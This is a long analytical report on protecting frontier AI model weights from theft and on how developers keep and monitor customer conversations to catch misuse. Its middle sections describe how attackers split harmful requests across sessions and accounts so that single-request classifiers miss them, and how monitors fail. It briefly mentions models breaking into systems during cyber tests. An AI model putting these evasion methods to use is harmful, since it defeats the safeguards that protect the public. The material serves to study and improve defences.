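- In 2024, researchers at the security company Wiz reached customers' private models on Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, three services that host AI models. They uploaded malicious models and broke out of the area reserved for their own account, as TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) describes. The services then fixed the flaws.
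- In 2025, an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI left an account key in public code. The key gave access to at least 60 private models and still worked almost two months after a security company had warned the employee, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025). Anyone who found it could have sent the models requests, but could not have downloaded the weights.

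In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors had used the restricted model Mythos Preview without permission. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took weights or got into the company's core networks.

The nearest thing to a confirmed theft came in autumn 2026 at Fireworks AI, a hosting company rather than a developer of frontier models. It runs open models for more than 10,000 business customers, many of whom adapt the models with their own data. On 6 October, Fireworks discovered that somebody was using its internal credentials. It first said it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models. On 24 October, attackers got into its development machines through a cloud provider that had itself been breached the day before. In November, Fireworks confirmed that intruders had reached some customers'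 datasets and incomplete model weights, according to 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*.

Accounts differ on which break-in at Fireworks AI exposed the weights. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* attributes the exposure to the first, which would mean that the company's early reassurance was wrong. Inc. Russia attributes it to the second. Both report access to the weights, but that does not prove that anyone has a working copy. The weights are for adapted versions of open models, which are worth much less to a state than Astra.

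The case still shows how an attacker can go through a chain of suppliers to reach weights that a developer has handed to a partner, even if the developer guards its own buildings well. The breach at the cloud provider led to one at Fireworks, which held data belonging to Uber, Notion and the coding company Cursor. Cursor said the attacker began with a key it had given Fireworks, and later used other exposed credentials to publish malicious software under Cursor's name.

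The reports about OpenAI and Anthropic contain no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models, as ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* points out.

### Why the silence proves little

Copying model weights leaves the original files in place, so a developer learns of a theft only if its monitoring detects the intruder or the copy turns up somewhere. A criminal might well sell or publish the copy. An intelligence service would have strong reason to run it secretly on its own machines, where the developer could not observe the model or check it for a watermark. A developer that discovers a theft may also prefer not to disclose it.

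Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone puts the chance that a state has already stolen a frontier model at 30%, and thinks the public would have heard about such a theft 20% of the time. Hearing nothing should lower the estimate to

(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70) = 26%.

If the public would hear about a theft 90% of the time, the same lack of reports would lower the estimated probability from 30% to 4%. The lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence that criminals have not stolen and published a leading model, but poor evidence about whether states have stolen one. For states, the estimate stays close to the initial 30%, which was a guess.

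### What the law requires and who can check

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law does not specify a security level, so a developer could comply by truthfully describing SL2 measures and applying them.

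SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. But the theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer that discovers a silent theft may not have to report it as one. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require independent security audits, so the attorney general depends on what companies publish and on whistleblowers, whom the law protects.

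The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and their physical infrastructure adequately. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign it must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including at least insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attackers they expect given what their models can do. A developer whose model can break into networks unaided would find it hard to argue that no state is interested in stealing it.

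OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused. Signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the exfiltration of weights, generally within five days. The code drops its security requirements for any model less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain nothing from stealing it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines. These powers give it a much better chance than California of discovering that a developer's description is untrue.

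Both regimes begin with documents that the developer writes about itself. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company could not game. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its usual policy, which Mowshowitz takes as proof that companies will prepare one document for the law and another for real use. The reason may be more innocent, since a company could separate the two so that it can change its own policy without changing its legal duties. Either way, an outsider would have to test the systems to find out whether a bribed administrator could steal the weights, because a document cannot show that.

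Two federal proposals, neither of which is law, would go further than SB 53. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, the FRONTIER Act, from US representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would apply SB 53's duties nationally and add an emergency power to shut systems down. It would also permanently override state laws. Anthropic has proposed federal security requirements for weights, a risk report at least every six months and at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to the company, according to The Decoder.

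### The case for stopping states

Arnold wants AI developers treated as strategic national assets, with safeguards that could withstand attacks by determined states. The argument has four premises: the weights are worth a state's effort to steal, present defences would fail to stop it, better defences are feasible, and the added security is worth the delay. The argument fails if any premise is false, so each needs to be checked separately.

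### What a state would gain

A state that steals a model saves the billions of dollars that training now costs and escapes the developer's safeguards. Theft would especially help a country short of advanced chips, because running a model takes far fewer of them than training one. Arnold cites extensive evidence of persistent Chinese attempts to steal intellectual property from American technology companies, including developers of frontier models.

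The best reason to doubt that stolen weights are so valuable is the availability of open-weight models. If anyone can download an equally good model in nine months, theft gives only a nine-month head start. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of the main Chinese developers, many of which publish their weights. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, put the lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The security expert Alex Stamos told Axios that China may have very good models it has not shown anyone, in which case it would have even less to gain from theft.

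The gap can also be shorter for particular tasks. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi 2.5, which was released in late January, one or two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Kimi was competitive with both on structured cybersecurity tasks but weaker at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities, the skills that make a model most dangerous if misused.

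A lead of a few months can also matter a great deal. GPT-6 Astra solved AISI's cyber range in every run, while its predecessor never solved it. A state that obtained Astra before comparable models became public would have an advantage for as long as most organisations still had flaws that such a model can find. Defenders can use the same months to fix those flaws. Even if China has excellent private models, other states with skilled hackers but no leading AI developer would still gain from a theft.

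Distillation also weakens the premise, because it copies some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for 16 million exchanges with Claude, The Next Web reports. Google found similar attempts against its Gemini models, according to Just Security. A state that can get much of what it wants this way has less reason to mount a top-priority operation to steal the weights. But distillation produces only an approximate copy, takes computing power for training and relies on accounts that the developer can close, whereas stealing the weights gives the state the complete model at once.

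Open-weight models therefore limit how long a set of weights needs the strongest protection, but that protection is still worthwhile. The EU code already reflects this by exempting models that public ones have overtaken. It is also consistent with the position of Anthropic, which opposes a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. Developers should put their strongest security around their newest models and relax it once comparable weights are public.

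### Whether present defences would fail

The ratings, Anthropic's own report and the failures of 2026 all support this premise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes its models' break-ins during cyber tests partly to "a failure of operational security". A foreign intelligence service would plan more carefully than a model that found an open connection by chance.

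The December ratings are hearsay, nobody has shown a successful theft, and the companies have changed a lot since the summer. The restricted clusters may already have made Anthropic's newest weights safer than the company as a whole, which an average rating would hide. Even so, the premise holds unless the ratings are wrong by at least a full level, because a leading state's standard operations have ten times the budget and staff of the attackers SL3 is meant to stop.

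The premise is only that current defences give a state a substantial chance of stealing the weights, not that theft is certain. States have many targets, and even a weakly protected developer may escape for a while because attackers are busy elsewhere or make a mistake.

### Whether better defences are feasible

RAND's SL3 controls would take months to implement, and Anthropic's new clusters show that a company can restrict its most sensitive work without waiting for the rest of its systems. Full SL5 is years away except at specialised centres with few users. Arnold notes that secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build, while AI advances within months. The models that most need SL5 in the next two years will probably not get it.

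Developers also cannot fully protect their weights on their own. Rosen wants the government to give them classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. A company that does not know how a foreign intelligence service has broken into similar networks has to prepare for every kind of attack or guess which ones to expect.

AI companies stand to lose a commercial lead worth billions if their models are stolen, but they don't bear the losses when somebody uses a stolen model to attack a hospital or a power company. They will therefore tend to spend too little on security. Advocates of light regulation, as Arnold describes their view, argue that the companies already have strong incentives to protect themselves. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A rule would also help the more careful companies,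 because their rivals would have to pay for security too.

Government agencies that help protect a company by vetting its staff and inspecting its buildings gain influence over it, which they could use for purposes other than security. Congress could reduce this danger by limiting what agencies may demand and letting courts review those demands, but the companies would still be less independent than they are now.

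### The price of delay

The isolation and access limits that Rosen calls for could slow research, but no developer has published a full account of how much. The best public figure is Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial in a race" whose leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay also covers alignment work, so the figure overstates the time needed for weight security alone.

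A simple calculation helps to put six weeks in proportion. Suppose that what matters is a lead of L months over a foreign rival, that a theft would wipe it out, and that better security costs d months. The delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of theft by more than d/L. Six weeks is about 1.4 months, which gives these thresholds:

| Lead over the rival | Reduction in the chance of theft that justifies six weeks |
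|---|---|
| 6 months | 23 percentage points |
| 9 months | 15 percentage points |
| 12 months | 12 percentage points |

Moving from SL3 to SL4 could plausibly achieve a reduction of that size if a state is trying hard, since SL4 is meant to stop most of a leading state's standard operations, but better locks on one cluster might not. The calculation leaves out the harm that a stolen model could do to third parties, which would strengthen the case for more security. It also assumes that the delay happens only once. If strict controls permanently made research 10% slower, the developer would lose more than a month of progress every year, and the benefits and drawbacks would be much more evenly balanced.

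The comparison is harder for a single company than for a country. An American developer that pauses alone may lose customers and staff to another American developer, and a thief can steal that developer's weights instead. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei therefore wants regulators to be able to block the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence of the long-term cost, but investors evidently did not think that a six-week delay would ruin the company.

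### The encryption findings

On 2 December, two days before the Financial Times story, the US National Security Agency said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. In a joint statement with the agency, other US officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread. OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography, and major technology companies called for a faster move to stronger encryption. Free Press Journal reported that, according to US officials, both AI companies had developed software that can break certain encryption standards.

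Neither the officials nor the companies have said publicly which standards are affected. The technology companies want a faster move to methods designed to resist quantum computers, which suggests that the discoveries concern public-key encryption. This type of encryption lets strangers agree on a secret key over an open network, and a large quantum computer could also break it.

The discoveries make the weights more valuable to a state. Intelligence services may already be storing encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later ("harvest now, decrypt later"). A service with years of stored diplomatic messages would gain a great deal from a model that could rediscover the technique, even if the developer never published it. The open-weight objection is weaker here because a few months' head start could be enough to read secrets in the stored traffic, which later improvements in encryption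 can't protect.

A method for breaking a code may fit in a few pages, so developers have to keep such discoveries secret as well as protecting the weights.

The same discoveries could also weaken the protection of the weights. Developers encrypt weights when moving them between sites, but someone who recorded a transfer might be able to decrypt it later if the two sites had agreed on their key by a vulnerable method. The model could be months or years old by then, and therefore less valuable. Diplomatic and military secrets, however, can stay sensitive for decades, so traffic that a state has already recorded remains at risk even after every bank and ministry has changed its encryption.

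## Why developers keep records of use, and what retention means

To find customers who use a hosted model for attacks, a developer has to examine how people use its service. In June 2026, Anthropic decided that doing so for its strongest models required keeping business customers' conversations for 30 days, even where it had previously agreed to keep nothing. Many customers objected, and in September it made some concessions.

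### Storing, analysing, reading and training

A customer who asks whether a developer "keeps" its data may be asking whether the developer stores conversations, lets software analyse them, lets staff read them, or trains models on them. A developer that promises not to do one of these may still do some of the others.

A developer can analyze conversations without storing them for long. A classifier can check a prompt and its response while the server is handling them, and the server can then delete both. A developer can also store conversations without reading them or training on them. For example, a company can hold a month of encrypted conversations that no employee ever opens. By default, OpenAI keeps most of what businesses send it for up to 30 days, but since March 2023 it has not trained on this data unless the customer opts in.

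Storage, automated analysis, staff review and training carry different risks. Thieves can take stored conversations, and courts can demand them. Automated analysis can wrongly flag an honest customer. An employee who reads a flagged conversation may learn a rival's plans, and a model trained on conversations might repeat parts of them to a stranger. A bank may therefore accept automated analysis but refuse to let the developer's staff read its conversations.

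Records about a conversation can reveal information even if the developer deletes the conversation itself. Suppose a developer deletes every prompt but records that a certain law firm sent 40 requests on Tuesday that a classifier labelled "exploit development". That record still reveals something about the firm's client. OpenAI's terms distinguish customer content, such as prompts and responses, from metadata derived from it, such as classifier results. Zero data retention (ZDR) removes the content from OpenAI's monitoring logs, but it does not mean that OpenAI keeps no records at all.

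### OpenAI's retention terms

Businesses usually reach OpenAI's models through its API, which lets their own software send requests. OpenAI may store two kinds of data from the API: abuse-monitoring logs, which help the company enforce its rules, and "application state", which is data a feature must store to work, such as an uploaded file.

| Arrangement | Abuse-monitoring logs | Application state |
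|---|---|---|
| Default | May include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days | Depends on the feature |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | No prompts or responses | Depends on the feature |
| Zero data retention | No prompts or responses | None for eligible features, with a few exceptions |
| Safety Retention | May include prompts and responses that classifiers flag, which staff may read | Otherwise unchanged |

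OpenAI can keep the default logs for longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Customers need OpenAI's approval for Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR, and those who get it become responsible for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's policies.

OpenAI can still store some data from a customer with zero data retention (ZDR). One feature is not eligible for ZDR, so it may keep storing whole conversations until the customer deletes them, even with ZDR switched on. OpenAI may also hold encrypted intermediate calculations on its GPU machines for up to 24 hours to answer repeated prompts faster. If an automatic scan finds possible child sexual abuse material in an uploaded image, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review even under ZDR.

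OpenAI imposes Safety Retention, whereas customers choose the other arrangements. It reserves the right to withdraw ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring from specific customers on particular models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It has to notify them in writing first. It may then keep whatever its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and staff may read it. (A related arrangement, Private Retention, stores content in encrypted form and rules out human review unless the law requires it.)

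Under Safety Retention, OpenAI keeps only what classifiers select, so it keeps no copy of a request that looks harmless by itself. This suits investigating a customer already under suspicion, but it is much less useful for discovering an operation made up of harmless-looking requests, the kind that worries Anthropic.

### The argument for keeping everything

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues for keeping all traffic to its strongest models. Serious misuse is often spread over many requests and accounts, so a classifier that checks one request at a time will miss it. Finding it requires software that compares requests, so the developer has to keep prompts and responses for a time. There is good evidence for the first step of this argument, that misuse is often spread out, but the evidence gets weaker with each later step.

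Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) provides the best public evidence that attackers spread their work out. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic calls GTG-10007, targeted about 50 organisations, including schools, retailers, manufacturers, energy companies and government agencies. Anthropic believes the group's Chinese-speaking operators were probably based in Changsha, and identified two of them as undergraduates. The group took student data from an education-technology company and citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency, and got into a retailer's production systems.

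The group divided this work into parallel streams. One attempted intrusions, another scouted foreign government networks, and others searched security products for flaws, developed malware or built systems for collecting intelligence. Sometimes a lead AI agent split a job among many subagents. The operators also saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions so a new session could continue where an earlier one had stopped. Anyone looking at a single session would have seen only a small part of the operation.

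This is strong evidence that misuse can be spread out, but it does not show that spreading it out kept the group hidden. Anthropic does not say how it found GTG-10007 or whether a classifier had flagged any single request. Some of the work, such as repeatedly testing exploits against security products, might well have looked suspicious even in a single session.

Other cases involved many accounts. CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, which it accused of copying Claude's abilities through distillation. At the peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day. That is at most about 860 per account, which would be unremarkable for a business with a product built on Claude, so the pattern was much easier to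 recognise across the accounts than in any one of them.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and says they are not typical. It can also report only the operations it noticed. None of the cyber operations used Fable or a Mythos-class model, the models the 30-day rule covers. The September report therefore gives good reasons to look for misuse across requests, but no example of Anthropic using the rule to catch an attacker.

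### What single-request checks miss

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested the second step more directly in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They gave models 50 harmful biology questions that well-guarded models usually refuse. GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly when asked outright. When a weaker model broke the questions into innocent-looking parts and combined GPT-5's replies, the figure rose to about 51%. The set was small and the questions were multiple-choice, but the result shows that a model can refuse a question and still supply most of the answer through its replies to the parts.

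A harmful task split across messages in one conversation is easier to detect than one split across accounts. The model needs the earlier messages to reply, so a classifier can check them at the same time. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes conversations in which every message scores below the alarm threshold but the conversation as a whole becomes unsafe. Software can add up the scores during the conversation and the developer can delete everything at the end, so detecting this kind of misuse doesn't require keeping conversations for a month.

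Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built an AI system that spread cyber tasks across separate accounts and tested how well an ordinary monitor, which checks one conversation at a time, could detect the attacks. At modest false-alarm rates, the monitor caught almost every attack that stayed within a single conversation but only about 20% of those spread over several accounts.

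They then built a second monitor that groups similar conversations from different accounts. If enough suspicious conversations collect in one group, a language model examines them together. The researchers hid attacks in simulated traffic and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the grouping monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks and the ordinary monitor caught 75%, at similar false-alarm rates. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the grouping monitor caught 66% and the ordinary monitor caught 55%.

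So the ordinary monitor missed a lot but was still useful, partly because an attacker has to get every piece of the task past it. If a monitor had an independent 3% chance of flagging each of 30 pieces, it would flag at least one 60% of the time. Timing also matters, because an attacker may do most of the damage before the first alarm. In one comparison at the higher traffic level, the slowest 1% of detections came after about 25 harmful steps with the grouping monitor and 37 with the ordinary one.

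Brown and colleagues used a small and fairly old model as the judge in both monitors, and a company's own classifiers may be much better. The attacks in the study were also training exercises rather than real intrusions. The results support adding comparisons between accounts to single-request checks, but they do not show that single-request checks cannot catch this kind of misuse.

### Ten million sessions

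A developer also needs to compare requests because serious misuse is rare. In a hypothetical example, a service handles ten million sessions, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, which would be very good performance.

The detector finds 95 of the 100 malicious sessions. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900 sessions, or about 10,000. Only 95 of the roughly 10,095 flags, or 0.94%, are real. If a person needed ten minutes to check each flag, checking all of them would take about 1,700 hours. The developer also could not suspend every flagged account, because that would punish more than 100 honest customers for each attacker.

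Now suppose the 100 malicious sessions belong to five operations of 20 sessions each, and the developer can sort all its traffic into groups of 20 related sessions. That makes 500,000 groups, of which five are malicious. The developer raises an alarm only when the detector flags several sessions in the same group. In a harmless group, the number of false flags follows a binomial distribution, so the chance of at least three is

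1 − 0.999²⁰ − 20(0.001)(0.999)¹⁹ − 190(0.001)²(0.999)¹⁸ ≈ 0.0000011.

Multiplying this by 499,995 harmless groups gives about 0.6 false alarms. The table compares the rules.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flagged session | 95 sessions | About 10,000 sessions | 0.9% |
| Two flagged sessions in a group | 5 operations | About 94 groups | 5% |
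| Three flagged sessions in a group | 5 operations | About 0.6 groups | 90% |

Grouping sessions also helps catch well-disguised attacks. If attackers hid their purpose well enough that the detector flagged only 30% of their sessions, an operation of 20 sessions would still have at least three flags about 96% of the time. So a weak detector can find most operations if the developer can tell which sessions belong together.

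The example assumes that false alarms are independent, but in practice they are not. A company that tests its clients' network security will set off the detector repeatedly. Suppose 1,000 of the harmless groups belong to security teams and the detector flags 10% of their sessions. About 320 of those groups would then have at least three flags, and the share of alarms that are real would fall from 90% to about 1.5%. Knowing who these customers are would help more than a better classifier.

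The example also assumes the developer can group sessions correctly. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a complete history of requests may not be enough if the developer cannot tell which accounts belong to the same attacker.

Measured false-alarm rates are also much higher than 0.1%. In the test with 100 harmless conversations for each malicious one, the grouping monitor refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations, which would mean about 147,000 out of ten million. The example has 100,000 harmless sessions for each malicious one, a thousand times the ratio in that test. Brown and colleagues found that the advantage of comparing accounts shrinks but persists as harmless traffic grows very large, so it is uncertain how much of it would remain on a real service.

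### How much a developer has to store

Investigators need records of some kind. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a cyber-espionage operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive work. According to Brown and colleagues, Anthropic identified the misuse by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

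Records also help when the first warning comes from outside the developer. Anthropic began investigating a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the research group INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner. An outside tip can lead a developer to an account, but if the developer has deleted the account's records, it can only wait for new activity.

A developer that keeps records of use does not have to store everything. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, tested one model that judged each session separately and another that received a log of every incoming prompt in order. Both lost roughly half their recall (the share of attacks they caught) when tested on attacks that were visible only across sessions. The full log did not prevent this drop, probably because a few important lines are hard to find in a very long record. Azarafrooz proposes keeping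 a limited selection of the most suspicious fragments instead.

The grouping monitor works in a similar way. It keeps summaries of its groups and a store of suspicious conversations, removes duplicates, and passes only the strongest evidence to the language model. Selecting evidence reduces how much a developer stores, but an early step in an attack may look innocent, and the software will probably discard it before anyone knows that it mattered. With a full record, investigators can go back and find that step.

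OpenAI accepts that serious misuse may be visible only across many interactions, but rejects Anthropic's original conclusion that the developer has to hold that history in a form its employees could read. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, previewed a system that compares related interactions without letting the company's staff see them. Both companies agreed that software needs some history to work with, although Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented them as taking opposite sides. The evidence on distributed attacks does not show that the developer has to keep this history in a form its employees could read.

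### Why 30 days

Neither OpenAI's terms nor Anthropic's explanation of its rule gives a reason for choosing 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues only that effective detection requires storing data "for a meaningful period of time". That is a reason to keep data for more than a few minutes, but it would support 14 or 90 days as well as 30.

A 30-day record would cover some published cases much better than others. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one stolen key for about three weeks, and a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. A 30-day record would cover all or nearly all of either, while a seven-day record would cover about a third of the first and less than a quarter of the second. The distillation attributed to Alibaba ran from May to July. If Anthropic had first noticed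 it at the end of July, a 30-day record would have reached back only to the start of that month.

However, these durations are poor evidence of how long developers should keep records, because they depend partly on when Anthropic intervened. A developer with better monitoring would have stopped the same attackers sooner and needed a shorter record to do it.

Investigations also take time. After detecting the 2025 espionage operation, Anthropic spent ten days investigating it, banning accounts and notifying victims, according to LexisNexis (2025). A system that deletes data after 30 days would lose the oldest ten days of its records during an investigation of that length. Developers avoid this by exempting flagged material from deletion. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* reports that Anthropic can keep content flagged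 by its safety systems for up to two years.

Keeping data for longer can make detection worse. Brown and colleagues had people attack successive versions of their monitor for two months and found that ambiguous conversations stayed in its memory too long, causing many false alarms. Longer storage also gives an intruder more to steal. Keeping data for 30 days is a plausible convention, but little evidence supports it. A developer could largely settle how long to keep data by rerunning its monitoring on past cases with seven, 14, 30 and 90 days of data and publishing how many cases it would have found each time.

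### Anthropic's rule for Mythos-class models

Anthropic's retention rule took effect on 9 June 2026, the day it announced Fable 5. It applied to "covered models", meaning the Mythos class and any later models that Anthropic judged similarly capable. Consumer plans did not change, because Anthropic already stored those conversations. Businesses with zero data retention (ZDR) could keep it for older models but had to accept storage to use covered models. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* said the rule overrode businesses' earlier zero-retention agreements.

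The rule also applied to customers who used Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. They had to switch storage on, although the data stayed with the cloud provider.

Anthropic limited what its own staff could do with the stored conversations:

- By default, nobody at the company could read them.
- A person could review a conversation only through a controlled route, for example after an automated system had flagged it for possible harm.
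- Only a small set of approved reviewers could use that route.
- A tamper-proof log recorded every access, and reviewers could not suppress or change the entries.
- The system deleted conversations after 30 days, unless it had flagged them or the law required Anthropic to keep them.

The log is the most useful of these protections against a dishonest reviewer, provided someone independent of the reviewers examines it. Anthropic offered eligible organisations their own audit logs of access and the option of managing the encryption keys, so they had some means of checking. Other customers had to trust Anthropic to check its own staff.

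In a risk report quoted by Business Today, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be "unpopular" with customers and could harm its business, especially if competitors did not adopt similar rules. It nevertheless called the rule "essential" for stopping attacks that span many requests. Its willingness to take that risk suggests that it believed the rule was needed, but it could be mistaken.

Microsoft immediately limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the new terms, Reuters reported on 10 June, citing The Verge. Microsoft was concerned about customer data and confidential information, which an investigation of flagged content could have exposed to a rival company, according to Windows Central. The company restricted its staff's use even though it also sold access to the model through its own cloud service.

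Anthropic later described more specific problems that regulated firms had. A bank that gives its data to a new supplier may have to notify all its customers and change its contracts. Many firms also operate under rules about who may see privileged legal documents, non-public information or reports on drug safety. They already employ people trained and cleared to read this material, but Anthropic's approved reviewers were not among them, however well Anthropic logged their access.

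### The change of 1 September

On 1 September, less than two weeks after OpenAI's preview, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers store the monitoring data in cloud accounts they control. It had consulted more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. The new system was not ready, so Anthropic offered eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in the meantime.

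Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported this as a retreat under pressure from business customers. The pressure was real, but the headline overstates the change. Anthropic gave up holding the data itself for some customers, but still maintains that somebody has to hold it. As The Stack pointed out, the new system still requires customers to store data that Anthropic's software can monitor.

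The 30-day rule also remains the default. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists models up to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 of 9 November, gives these terms:

| | Standard terms | Temporary exception |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Everyone else | Eligible organisations |
| Models | All covered models | Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 |
| Permitted use | Any that Anthropic's policies allow | Mainly the customer's own internal applications |
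| Storage by Anthropic or the cloud provider | At least 30 days | None |

OpenAI keeps data for a maximum of 30 days by default, with some exceptions. Anthropic now describes 30 days as a minimum, after which it deletes the data automatically unless a safety investigation or the law requires otherwise. Anthropic can also change or withdraw the temporary exception, for instance in response to misuse.

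The exception is hard to reconcile with the claim that retention is essential. Anthropic still runs its classifiers on these customers' requests as they arrive, but it has no stored conversations to compare afterwards. It may reasonably think that an established bank using Fable for its own work is unlikely to attack anybody, but the criminals and the hacktivist in the September report used keys stolen from legitimate customers. The hacktivist rotated among the keys so that the attacks blended in with the owners' normal traffic.

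## Studying use in bulk without reading conversations

A developer can learn what customers do with its model without staff reading their conversations. Software summarises the conversations, and staff see only descriptions of large groups of them. Anthropic published such a system, Clio, in December 2024. Later work usually cites it as the origin of the approach, although software for grouping and summarising text already existed.

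### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five main steps:

1. A small Claude model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other private details.
2. Another program converts each answer into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and uses them to sort the conversations into groups called clusters.
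3. Clio drops every cluster that has too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. A larger Claude model writes a title and a two-sentence description of each remaining cluster. It works from a sample of the summaries and from similar summaries just outside the cluster, which help it say what makes the cluster distinctive.
5. A further model grades each description for privacy from 1 to 5. Clio removes those graded 1 or 2, which could identify a person, a small group or a particular organisation.

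If 3,000 people asked for help with firewalls, an analyst might see a cluster called "Configure and troubleshoot firewalls" and its size, but none of the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49, so a developer could afford to run this analysis routinely.

### How Anthropic tested it

To measure Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, on topics chosen in advance. Clio sorted 94% of them into the correct category out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set, about harmful topics, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues think this was partly because Claude is reluctant to write such material, which made the test data worse, and partly because some of the categories overlapped.

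Clio received the correct categories beforehand and only had to match its clusters to them. The 94% therefore shows that it sorts conversations well, but not that it would discover a kind of misuse nobody had thought of. The researchers also ran it without the categories and judged the results sensible, but did not score them.

To test privacy, the researchers ran an automated grader, also a Claude model, on 5,000 real conversations. It found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the final cluster descriptions. The grader was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, many of which the researchers had made by adding fictional private details to harmless descriptions. These tests didn't include attempts to trick the system.

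### Coordinated abuse and classifier errors

In late September 2024, Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, according to *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's post accompanying the paper. Clio also found accounts reselling access to Claude and a group using one elaborate prompt for sexual role-play. These kinds of misuse are easier to see across many requests than in a single one, though none of these cases was a cyberattack.

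Anthropic also used Clio to look for mistakes in its existing safety classifiers. A Claude model scored 500,000 conversations for harm, and the researchers compared the average score in each cluster with how often the classifiers had flagged it. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the researchers found several kinds of error:

- The classifiers wrongly flagged job seekers' CVs, combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons, and programming questions related to security or networking.
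- They often missed translations of sexually explicit text.
- They flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

The false alarms about security questions matter most for cyber misuse because they affect the people who defend networks. Clio found them as a group, which helps more in correcting a classifier than a few individual complaints would.

### Later uses and similar tools

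Anthropic has since applied Clio to more than four million conversations to study which economic tasks people do with Claude. Anthropic (2026) reported that by August 2026 it had renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside groups use it. Researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations but received only cluster descriptions and counts.

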